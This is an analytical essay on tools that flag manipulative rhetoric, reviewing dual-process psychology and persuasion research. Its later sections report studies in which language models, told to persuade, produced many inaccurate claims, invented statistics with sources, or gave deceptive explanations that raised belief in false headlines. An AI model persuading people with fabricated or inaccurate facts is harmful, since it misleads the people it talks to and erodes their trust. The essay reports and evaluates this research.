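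The list of things to flag is broader than Vigil's. It includes loaded language and fallacies, but also selective quotation, misleading statistics, and citations that do not support the claim. To find these, the system would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the cited works, classify possible problems, and estimate how serious each one is. Showing every flag would produce a patchwork of highlights, so the system would then choose which to show based on how clear they were and how often the same problem had already come up in the piece.

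Forethought's design therefore assesses rhetoric and truth together. In the Mill Road case, it might point out that the expert's report predicts a small fall in trade, not a "death sentence". Vigil could not detect this discrepancy because it looks only at the wording.

Checking sources is expensive. Forethought assumes that each sentence takes five calls to a language model, at 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) per call. Someone who reads 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences per page, would need 600 sentences checked, which takes 3 million tokens. At late 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with better models. Forethought concludes that most people could not afford to run these checks all the time, but that the cost could be worthwhile for texts with many readers, who can all use the same analysis. Vigil's in-browser model costs the reader nothing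 per post, but it is much smaller.

Vigil and Forethought differ mainly in how their flags are supposed to help. Vigil has to change how a reader thinks within a few seconds. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from writers, who would have less reason to mislead if they knew it would make them look bad. A flag can deter writers even if it appears after people have read the text and most readers ignore it, as long as editors, rivals or employers pay attention. This effect doesn't depend on whether "butcher" works on the fast system or the slow one.

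Forethought also suggests a "write mode", in which the system points out problems to writers before they publish. This would avoid much of the trouble with rewriting. The shopkeeper would see that "nobody wants" is an exaggeration and could change it or keep it, so readers would get words he had chosen himself.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. Its flags must be accurate enough for a writer's reputation to depend on them. The results from Fettach and De Bie suggest that leading models in 2026, given brief instructions, could not identify the manipulative words in an article that reliably. The proposal also needs a public that punishes misleading rhetoric. A shopkeeper whose followers enjoy seeing the council insulted might be pleased to have a post highlighted in orange.

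## The case against dividing the mind into two systems

Vigil's designers took the two systems from Kahneman, who called them useful fictions. Some psychologists think psychology would be better off without them. When Evans and Stanovich defended dual-process theories in 2013, they opened with hostile quotations, including Gerd Gigerenzer's complaint that these theories are a step backwards "from precise theories to surrogates". The critics have not persuaded the field, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. But a designer who builds on the theory needs to know which parts are disputed.

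### Whether speed, effort, awareness and control go together

Psychologists usually describe fast thinking as quick, effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and slow thinking as the opposite in each respect. This list is most useful if the features occur together. Someone who shows that a slogan sways distracted people could then infer that it also works quickly and without their knowledge. If the features can occur separately, each of these claims needs its own evidence.

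Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, draw three points from that critique: speed and effort are matters of degree, the features said to distinguish the systems do not consistently occur together, and the supposed systems do not operate independently of each other. They add that six features with two values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If the features always came as two sets, 62 of those combinations would never occur, and in their view nobody had seriously tested whether those 62 are in fact absent.

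David Melnikoff and John Bargh looked for such combinations in 2018. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the debate, recounts several of their examples. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor her fingers, but she starts typing only when she means to write something, so her typing is both unconscious and intentional. Unconscious learning can also be slower and less efficient than learning from a verbal rule.

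Melnikoff and Bargh even use the bat-and-ball problem as an example. People can hardly stop "10 cents" from coming to mind, which makes the answer uncontrollable, but it comes to mind only if they intend to solve the problem. Melnikoff and Bargh make the same argument about a classic demonstration by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily, but people search for them only because they want to make the comparison.

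The distinctions matter for the shopkeeper's post about the Mill Road bus lane. A reader may see the word "butcher" without realizing that it has turned her against the council, and she would learn something from a highlight. Another reader may realize that the word has affected him and still feel angry. A highlight gives him no new information, and he can only distrust his reaction, as people learn to distrust how long the Müller-Lyer lines look. Calling both reactions "System 1" hides the fact that the first reader needs information and the second needs some other kind of help.

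Defenders of dual-process theory reply that they gave up the list long ago. Evans and Stanovich now distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 processing by whether it needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing uses working memory to reason about hypothetical situations. For example, a person planning how to get an apple down from a tree imagines it falling while keeping in mind that the real apple is still on its branch. Type 1 processing does not need working memory and runs on its own once something triggers it. Speed and the other features tend to go with one type or the other but do not define it. *Dual Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, a set of slides about their paper, adds that the phrase "dual systems" wrongly implies exactly two systems, which is more than most theorists want to claim.

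Evans and Stanovich, with Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and Valerie Thompson, made this reply to Melnikoff and Bargh in a 2018 letter. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) answered that a defining feature that need not correlate with anything else yields no predictions and so is not a theory. They also quoted earlier statements by the letter's signatories that conflicted with it. In 2017, De Neys had described Type 1 processing as "fast" and "autonomous", said that it "does not require working memory", and called it unconscious.

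The complaint about predictions is too strong. If a process needs working memory, a second task that fills working memory should disrupt it, and cognitive load experiments test this. Evans and Stanovich also wrote that there are good theoretical reasons to expect some correlation between the features. The quotations are a stronger objection, because they show how easily even specialists assume the whole list of features from one. Vigil's designers make the same mistake if they infer from the low effort of reading "butcher" that the word acts early and beyond the reader's control.

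### The same rules, used quickly or slowly

In place of two systems, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that all judgement works by rules of the form "if this cue is present, then make this judgement", and that people can use the same rule with or without thinking about it. For example, a player running to catch a high ball fixes his eyes on it and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, without thinking about the rule. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately. If another boat stays at a constant angle, they should change course to avoid a collision.

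On this account, intuition and deliberation differ in how hard a rule is to apply and in how much attention and motivation the person has. People who are distracted or indifferent use a rule that is easy to apply, while people who are attentive and motivated choose the one that seems to suit the situation best, which may still be a simple rule.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite experiments by Chun and Kruglanski (2006) on base rates, such as the share of engineers in the group a person comes from. Many two-system theorists would attribute the use of base rates to slow thinking. But when Chun and Kruglanski stated the base rate simply, people used it even under cognitive load. When people had to work it out from several subgroups, they used it only if they had enough attention.

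More effort does not always improve judgement. Experienced handball players judged a game scene better when they had no time to think than when they could inspect it for 45 seconds. In a comparison across 20 studies, counting the cues in favour of each option gave more accurate predictions, on average, than multiple regression, a statistical method that calculates a weight for every cue. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer conclude that accuracy depends on how well a rule fits the environment. Handball players quickly find out whether they were right, but a newspaper reader seldom learns whether a bus lane really was a "death sentence" for the shops, so her quick judgements about such claims have less chance to improve.

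The proposal's main weakness is how broadly it defines a rule. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer count conscious algorithms, unconscious associations and memories of earlier cases all as rules, while granting that these mechanisms differ in numerous ways. A designer needs to know about those differences to judge whether readers will respond to a warning. In one of Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's examples, shaded dots on a page look hollow or raised because the brain assumes that light comes from above. This assumption may have the same if-then form as a rule of judgement, but viewers cannot choose another rule for the dots, whereas Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe rules of judgement as flexible and open to unlearning.

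### The unimodel of persuasion

Kruglanski had earlier made a similar case about persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that peripheral cues and arguments do the same job. Both serve as evidence, and a person draws a conclusion from either with the help of something she already believes. They call this the unimodel. In their example, Dr. Smith, a noted environmental specialist, calls for a ban on freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. A listener could come to agree in two ways:

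| | From the argument | From the cue |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener already believes | If something thins the ozone layer, governments should ban it | If an expert gives an opinion, it is valid |
| The evidence | Freon thins the ozone layer | Dr. Smith is an expert |
| The conclusion | Governments should ban freon | Dr. Smith is right that governments should ban freon |

Two decades later, Kruglanski (2020) still presented cues and arguments as parallel syllogisms in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*. He agreed with dual-process theorists that people process information to different degrees, but denied that there are two kinds of persuasion.

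Supporters of the unimodel have to explain why cues and arguments have such different effects in experiments. People with a stake in an issue typically respond to the quality of the arguments, while people without one respond more to the speaker's expertise. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 prominent studies from the two dual-process research programmes and noted that the cues were usually short and came early, while the arguments were long and came late. One study described the speaker's expertise in 30 words and then gave several arguments. Another paired a short statement about the source with a 450-word product description. The cue came first in ten studies according to their table, or nine according to their text, and at the same time as the arguments in the rest. An unmotivated reader might take in the opening line and skim everything after it. The cue would then have more influence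 because it was easy to process, whatever kind of information it contained.

Some of the 13 studies fit this explanation less well. In Chaiken's 1980 experiment with the likable or insulting administrator, the passage about him was roughly as long as the arguments, yet it swayed only the students without a stake in the issue. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge the similar length in a note, but they judge the passage easier to process, and it did come before the arguments.

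To test their explanation, Kruglanski, Thompson and a colleague lengthened the cue. Students at the University of Maryland read about a plan to require final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some were told that the exam might be introduced at their own university the following year, and others that it might be introduced at universities in the Midwest. All then read a one-page résumé of a supporter named David Whittaker, followed by his letter with six arguments, four of them fairly weak. The résumé presented him either as an expert on university curricula or as a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren.

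In a second experiment, every student had a stake in the plan, and half of them had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. The table shows average support for the exam on a scale from −4 to 4.

| Students | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no stake | −0.01 | −0.54 |
| First experiment, stake | −0.95 | 0.22 |
| Second experiment, not distracted | −0.74 | 0.71 |
| Second experiment, distracted | 0.87 | 0.13 |

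Whittaker's expertise made a reliable difference only to students who had a stake and were paying full attention. This reverses the usual finding. In a third experiment, some students read the long résumé and others read a two-sentence summary of about 50 words. Distraction weakened the effect of expertise only for those who read the long résumé. A cue to authority can therefore require effort from readers to be effective, depending on how the writer presents it.

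The experiments were small, with about 16 students in each of the third one's eight groups, judging by the reported statistics. The first two experiments brought the cue closer in length to the arguments, but the résumé still came before the letter. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite later studies in which people again needed attention to use a lengthy curriculum vitae, so the result does not depend on these three experiments alone.

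Petty and his colleagues replied that the elaboration likelihood model distinguishes how people use information and had never sorted the information itself into cues and arguments by its content. Students who closely read a page of credentials because the exam affects them may be treating expertise as evidence about the plan's merits, which would put them on the central route.

This reply protects the model from the résumé experiments, but if expertise counts as an argument whenever people examine it closely, it becomes hard to say what result would count against the model. Kruglanski and Thompson replied to Petty's commentary and 14 others in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, arguing that the difference between routes then comes down to how thoroughly people process the evidence.

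Petty's side can also appeal to history. *Persuasion* (2008), an overview of the field, says that early researchers assumed each variable worked through a single process, and that they got so many inconsistent findings that the discipline "faced collapse". Theories with several processes then brought order to the field. But the unimodel does not bring back the old assumption, because it also lets the effect of expertise vary with motivation and attention.

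The claim that attitudes formed by the central route last longer is harder to settle. In a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker, students for whom an exam proposal was personally relevant kept their new attitudes for 10 to 14 days, while the others did not. But the researchers had paired the strong arguments with a prestigious source and the weak arguments with a less prestigious one. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that the motivated students may have thought carefully about the source as well. Careful thought about any evidence, including the source, might make an attitude last.

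The unimodel and the older models often lead to the same predictions about the Mill Road post. "A leading transport expert" is short and easy to take in, so it should sway a hurried reader on either view. The predictions differ if the shopkeeper adds a page about the expert's career. On the unimodel, a reader who slows down to study that page may end up *more* impressed by the expert.

### One process model for quick and careful choices

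Kruglanski and Thompson compared the effects of cues and arguments on people's attitudes. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested precise models of how people combine evidence. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks in 60 different tasks. For each task, a grid showed what four experts predicted for each stock and how often each expert had been right. They told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time.

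In one task, four experts made predictions about stocks A and B. They had been right 87, 87, 76 and 60 times out of 100. The first favoured both stocks, the second only A, and the third and fourth only B. Someone who follows the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks picks A. Someone who counts favourable predictions picks B, by three to two. Someone who weights each expert by how far his record exceeds chance picks A, which scores 0.74 (0.37 + 0.37) to B's 0.73 (0.37 + 0.26 + 0.10).

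Forst and Glöckner compared these three step-by-step methods with a parallel constraint satisfaction model. In this model, the experts and the stocks form a network, and activation passes between them in both directions. As one stock becomes more active than the others, the experts who favour it gain influence too, until the network settles on an option and the evidence that supports it. The network settles faster when the evidence is consistent, whereas adding up weighted predictions takes the same number of steps in every task, however much the experts disagree. Choices alone often could not distinguish the models, so Forst and Glöckner also used decision times and people's confidence.

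The instructions changed how people behaved. The deliberate group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and chose the statistically better stock 91 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent. Yet the network model was the best fit for 59 percent of all participants, and Forst and Glöckner found that the mix of best-fitting models did not differ significantly between the groups. The network model even predicted decision times and confidence somewhat better in the deliberate group, although a two-system theorist might have expected that group to shift towards step-by-step rules.

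The lack of a significant difference among 128 people does not prove that the two groups thought alike. Five and a half seconds is also long enough for some deliberation, and the intuitive group had no memory task to prevent it. Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuitive and deliberate decisions generally involve identical processes, since other tasks or stronger manipulations might bring in different ones. Their participants also saw all the evidence at once, including each expert's record, whereas the shopkeeper's post leaves out its expert's record.

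### Correct first answers

De Neys, a psychologist in Paris, has used the two-response method to test whether people need the slow system to solve problems like the bat and ball. He and Bence Bago reported in 2017 that people frequently gave the logically correct answer to reasoning problems on the hurried first attempt. They had little chance to deliberate, so they must often have reached the answer intuitively.

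De Neys concludes that fast and slow thinking can each produce both right and biased answers. In older two-system accounts, the slow system is supposed to step in when the fast answer is wrong. De Neys finds this puzzling, because the slow system would already have to be working on the problem to detect the error. He suggests that people have several intuitions at once, of different strengths, and go with the strongest unless another is close to it, in which case they feel uncertain and start to deliberate.

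His findings don't fit easily with Melnikoff and Bargh's claim that people new to the bat-and-ball problem nearly always think of 10 cents first. Both could be right if some people think of 10 cents and correct it within the deadline, or if those who answer correctly already knew the problem.

Defenders of dual-process theory concede much of this. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes at length from a 2012 chapter in which Jonathan Evans called it a fallacy to infer the type of processing from whether an answer is correct. People who reason explicitly may apply the wrong rule, and a sports fan may predict results quite well without reflection. Evans thinks laboratory puzzles favour Type 2 processing because they give people novel, abstract problems outside their expertise.

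If De Neys is right, a reader of the Mill Road post may feel angry at the council and at the same time doubt that *nobody* wants the bus lane. She will slow down if the doubt is strong enough to compete with the anger. But schools drill people in arithmetic and probability, and few people get comparable practice in judging political posts, so evidence of correct intuitions about puzzles does not show that most readers would feel this doubt.

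### The priming studies that failed to replicate

Kahneman's book also relied on social priming, the idea that a passing exposure to a word or image can change people's behaviour without their knowledge. In the best-known study, by Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996), students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age then walked down a corridor more slowly than others did. (Bargh later attacked the two types.) In 2011 Kahneman wrote of such results that "disbelief is not an option".

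In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with more people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a further experiment, students walked more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to. In 2018 researchers in 23 laboratories repeated another study, in which people had answered more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. The difference was 0.14 percentage points across the 23 laboratories, compared with 13 in the original study. Kahneman admitted in 2017 that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

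These failures remove one of the most striking reasons to think that stray words influence people without their noticing. They have much less bearing on loaded language, because a word like "butcher" describes the plan the reader is judging and she reads it as part of the claim, whereas the old-age words had nothing to do with walking down the corridor.

### What a designer could keep

These criticisms most weaken the premise that rhetorical cues persuade through the fast system. Melnikoff and Bargh's examples show that this premise combines separate claims about effort, speed, awareness and control. The résumé experiments show that a cue can take effort to process, and the failed replications of priming studies weaken the case for unconscious influence. A tool designer could still claim that short, prominent cues sway people more when they give a post little thought, as Kruglanski and Thompson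 would also expect.

The premise that cues act before readers evaluate truth is harder to defend. A cue that needs little effort does not have to act first. The unimodel also implies that a reader who thinks "an expert says so, so it is probably right" is already evaluating the claim. This applies less obviously to the word "butcher", which offers no comparable reason to believe anything. To justify putting flags ahead of fact-checks, the designers need direct evidence that cues act first, whether or not the mind has two systems.

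De Neys and Gigerenzer both cast doubt on the premise that deliberation corrects the error, and Evans agrees that it doesn't always do so. But Forst and Glöckner's participants chose slightly better when they took their time, even though one model fitted both the faster and slower groups. A designer can therefore expect some benefit from further thought without assuming that a separate system produces it. The participants could see the experts' records, which suggests that a flag on the phrase "a leading transport expert" would help more if it came with the expert's evidence.

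The remaining premise is that a tool can get readers to deliberate in time. This depends mostly on screens and attention, and none of the objections settles it. If De Neys is right that competing intuitions trigger deliberation, a flag has to raise enough doubt to rival the reader's first reaction. Rewriting the text works without making the reader doubt anything, and doesn't depend on a theory of two systems, because it removes the manipulative word.

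## The case that manipulation also works through reasoning

Someone can accept the division between fast and slow thinking and still doubt that manipulators exploit only fast thinking. An argument can also mislead a reader who follows it step by step. If the argument contains no loaded words, Vigil has nothing to highlight, and slowing down to think may only make the reader surer of a false conclusion.

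### Definitions that tie manipulation to mental shortcuts

Some definitions make it seem that manipulation works through the fast system. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion by AI systems into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation meets three conditions: it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics "or misrepresenting information"; and it is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions.

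El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, add several qualifications. They cite researchers who hold that emotion can be part of rational decision-making, and others who hold that a simple heuristic can beat a complex analysis. They also admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

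*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) assumes that manipulation depends on System 1 and rational persuasion on System 2, and concludes that persuasion aimed at fast thinking is the risky kind. The paper is a dissertation plan and does not test this assumption with an experiment. But the assumption could be built into software. Kong plans to label about 1,000 Reddit comments of each kind, and suggests that a language model could first judge which system a comment will engage, then use that judgment to decide whether the comment is manipulative.

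### An invented survey and a true warning

Suppose the Mill Road shopkeeper drops the insults and writes: "A survey of 1,200 shoppers found that 60 percent come here by car. If one driver in three goes elsewhere once the parking is gone, our shops will lose a fifth of their customers." The arithmetic is right, since a third of 60 percent is 20 percent, but he made up the survey. A reader who checks the arithmetic is using her slow system, and she is reasoning correctly from an invented number. None of Vigil's 14 techniques covers invented figures, which are easy to produce. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) found it straightforward to get GPT-4o-mini to write realistic but false statistics with sources.

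A defender of Kong's assumption could answer that the reader used fast thinking when she accepted the false 60 percent figure without checking it. That may well be what happens. But she would have accepted a real survey's figure in the same way and reasoned to the same conclusion. The two cases differ in whether the survey exists, and if her thinking is the same in both, it can't be what makes one of them manipulation.

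A sign on a beach shows a hand sinking beneath a wave, above the words "DANGER. Rip current. Three people drowned here in August." A swimmer sees it, feels afraid and turns back within seconds, without weighing any evidence. If the current is dangerous and the three people did drown, his fear fits the facts, and on reflection he would probably be grateful for the sign. Yet the sign works about as fast as persuasion can. On Kong's assumption it would count as manipulative, and software that looks for appeals to fear might well flag it.

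The full definition from El-Sayed and colleagues classifies both cases correctly, because the survey misrepresents information and the sign does not make the swimmer's decision worse. But these criteria depend on truth and the quality of the decision, which software can't determine from the wording. It would need information about whether anyone surveyed the shoppers and how strong the current is.

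Designers of a tool like Vigil could still argue that fast cues might be a useful sign of manipulation, even if they don't define it, as long as manipulators use them much more than honest writers do. Whether they do depends on how people and machines persuade.

### Why people distrust fast persuasion

Many people seem to share Kong's view. Khon, Hang and Johnson (2026), in *Persuasion Processing Intuitions*, report four studies with 1,103 people. Participants judged persuasion more immoral and manipulative when they thought it targeted emotion and intuition than when they thought people would process it deliberately. They also saw the first kind as a greater threat to their autonomy, and it improved their attitudes less. This held for humour as well as appeals to pity.

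The research poster *Dual Process Intuitions*, by Khon, Chen and colleagues, describes three of the team's earlier studies in more detail. Participants judged 24 marketing tactics in one study and 25 advertisements in another. In the third, they saw a watch advertisement that relied either on a celebrity or on information. They rated their agreement with five statements about how people process each tactic or advertisement, such as "This ad relies on reason". For each extra point towards the slow end of that scale, rated immorality was 0.25 to 0.41 points lower.

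These ratings record what people *believe* about processing. Nobody in the three studies answered under a deadline or a memory load, so the results can't show that the celebrity worked faster than the information. The two scales also overlap. "This ad relies on reason" is partly a compliment, and one of the immorality items was "I feel manipulated when I encounter this tactic/ad". Some of the link may arise because people who dislike an ad rate it worse on both scales.

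Intuitions are some evidence of what a word means, and these suggest that speed is part of the everyday idea of manipulation. But speed and honesty may be correlated in ordinary advertising. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to ask people about cases like the beach sign and the invented survey, and tell them which claims were true. Probably few people who knew the survey was fake would judge it more kindly than the sign.

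The intuition may even help manipulators. The poster advises marketers, and potentially politicians, to "give the audience the perception of deliberate choice" by using persuasion that people associate with slow thinking. A dishonest campaigner could follow this advice by replacing slogans with made-up figures.

### How language models persuade without being asked

Language models already write in the style that people distrust least. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in 6,000 simulated conversations. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, and had a language model play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies and, for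 comparison, in 372 popular comments that people had written under the same posts.

Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 percent of the human comments. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' replies and 22.6 percent of the human comments, although on mental health the models' most common technique was encouragement. People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did, by 10.3 percentage points, and relied more on the testimony of non-experts, by 7.8 points. They also occasionally made threats, which the models never did.

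Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that people lean towards the peripheral route of Petty and Cacioppo's model, while language models concentrate on the central route. The labels can't establish that, because the route depends on how readers process a message, and the audit had no human readers. The audit does show a difference in style, which matters for detection because software trained to find the emotional pressure typical of human posts will find less of it in text from a language model.

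However, when the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent of replies, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 percent.

### The Hackenburg trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what changes people's minds, conducted with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

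They randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. A basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to give facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

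The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation and found 466,769 in total. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation between all the experimental conditions. The association is strong, but the experiments randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to give facts may also have changed its tone or the length of its replies.

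The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. A fact-checking model rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the share was lower where the models were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to give facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7 percent of those were inaccurate.

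This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it persuaded people no more than it did with the ordinary instruction to give facts. They take this as some evidence that the errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. The test is weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

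A follow-up changed the flow of information more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, and the researchers limited some of the models to the length and speed of a debater's replies.

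| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 | |

The restriction eliminated the models' lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated the restricted models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they taught, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable or understanding they were. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

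These results are a problem for Vigil's designers however people process the claims. The most persuasive instruction in the 2025 trials was to provide facts, and a detector of loaded language would flag little in a message full of plainly worded facts.

### Whether a mass of facts is itself a cue

The designers can reply that people may not have reasoned about all those facts. Thirty-seven claims are a lot to take in during a quarter of an hour, and people may just have been swayed by the number of them, as Petty and Briñol expect of unmotivated audiences. Fluent writing could also persuade people without much reasoning. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models wrote longer and more complex messages than people did and expressed more conviction. The models also became less persuasive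 over successive conversations, while the human persuaders did not, which might mean that participants learned to discount the style.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that the number of claims may act as a heuristic cue. Alternatively, each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Their data don't show which explanation is right. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against length itself being the cue. Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage either. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less.

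How long the effect lasts is another clue, because attitudes that people form with little thought should fade faster. Five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of the effect that remained was therefore at least as large for the models as for the human persuaders, although the models' rapid replies left participants less time to think of objections. This fits the idea that participants thought about what they read, but it doesn't show what they thought about. Someone who had thought hard about how well informed her partner seemed might also have kept her new opinion.

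*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people follow the reasons they get. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32.

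The logic of the explanation mattered too. People believed false headlines 0.35 of a point less when it did not support the verdict than when it did. Readers who noticed only that an explanation was present would not have made this distinction. Yet the logic made no reliable difference for true headlines, and people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no better protected than others. The large effect of the verdict without an explanation also suggests that many participants deferred to the system.

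An experiment to separate the two readings would have to vary the number of claims independently of their relevance. People could read a message against the Mill Road bus lane that contains either 6 or 24 specific claims, padded to the same length. In half the messages the claims would be about the bus lane, and in the other half they would be equally precise but irrelevant, such as the year the local library opened. Half the readers would also have to remember a pattern of dots while reading.

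| Comparison | If people reason from the claims | If the number of claims is a quick cue |
|---|---|---|
| 24 relevant claims instead of 6 | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| 24 irrelevant claims instead of 6 | Little change | More persuasion |
| The gain from more relevant claims, under memory load | Smaller | The same or larger |

The results might not clearly support either account. If irrelevant claims persuaded attentive readers but not distracted ones, the attentive readers would be deliberately using the number of claims as a cue, as the Maryland students apparently did with David Whittaker's long résumé. The researchers would also need to check that the distracted readers had taken in the claims at all.

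A tool should work differently depending on whether people treat a pile of claims as a quick cue or reason from them. If the claims work as a cue, a note that the message contains 24 claims and no sources might be enough to counter their effect. If people reason from the claims, asking them to slow down could lead them to study invented figures more closely. They would need someone to check the figures, because they are unlikely to manage it themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

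## Are statements believed before they are evaluated?

People may miss false claims because they believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and check it afterwards only if they have the time and energy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued for this view in the early 1990s. Kahneman adopted it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where the fast system tends to believe and doubting is left to the slow system. If Gilbert is right, his view gives some support to the premise of Vigil's designers that rhetoric sways readers before they consider whether a claim is true.

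### Two ways to run a library

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) contrast the views of two philosophers in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. Descartes thought that people can hold an idea in mind before they accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea means accepting it, so disbelief takes a further step.

Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library that holds millions of factual books and a few novels. Descartes's librarian reads each new book and gives it a red tag for fiction or a blue tag for fact, so an untagged book is one she has not read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction. This saves her a lot of work, but an unread novel looks the same as a factual book.

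The two librarians classify every book the same way if they have time to finish. If they are interrupted, Descartes's librarian says she doesn't know whether a new book is fact or fiction, while Spinoza's mistakes fiction for fact but never fact for fiction. Gilbert and colleagues therefore interrupted people who had just learned whether a statement was true, to see whether they would mistake false statements for true ones but not the reverse.

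### The interruption experiments

In their first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. They read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was made up. A few seconds later, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

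In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men. The experimenters said they had put some of the men in a happy mood and others in a sad one before asking them to smile, and they labelled each smile as true or false. This time the interruption was a tone that the women had to classify as high or low. The table shows how often people later remembered the label correctly.

| What people had seen | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
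|---|---|---|
| Hopi words labelled true | 55% | 58% |
| Hopi words labelled false | 55% | 35% |
| Smiles labelled true | 60% | 65% |
| Smiles labelled false | 65% | 35% |

Interruption harmed memory only for what was false, as Spinoza's view predicts. Whether the women saw the label before or after the face made no difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to start from disbelief, even when they know something false is coming. If they are right, a flag shown before a manipulative post would do little for a distracted reader.

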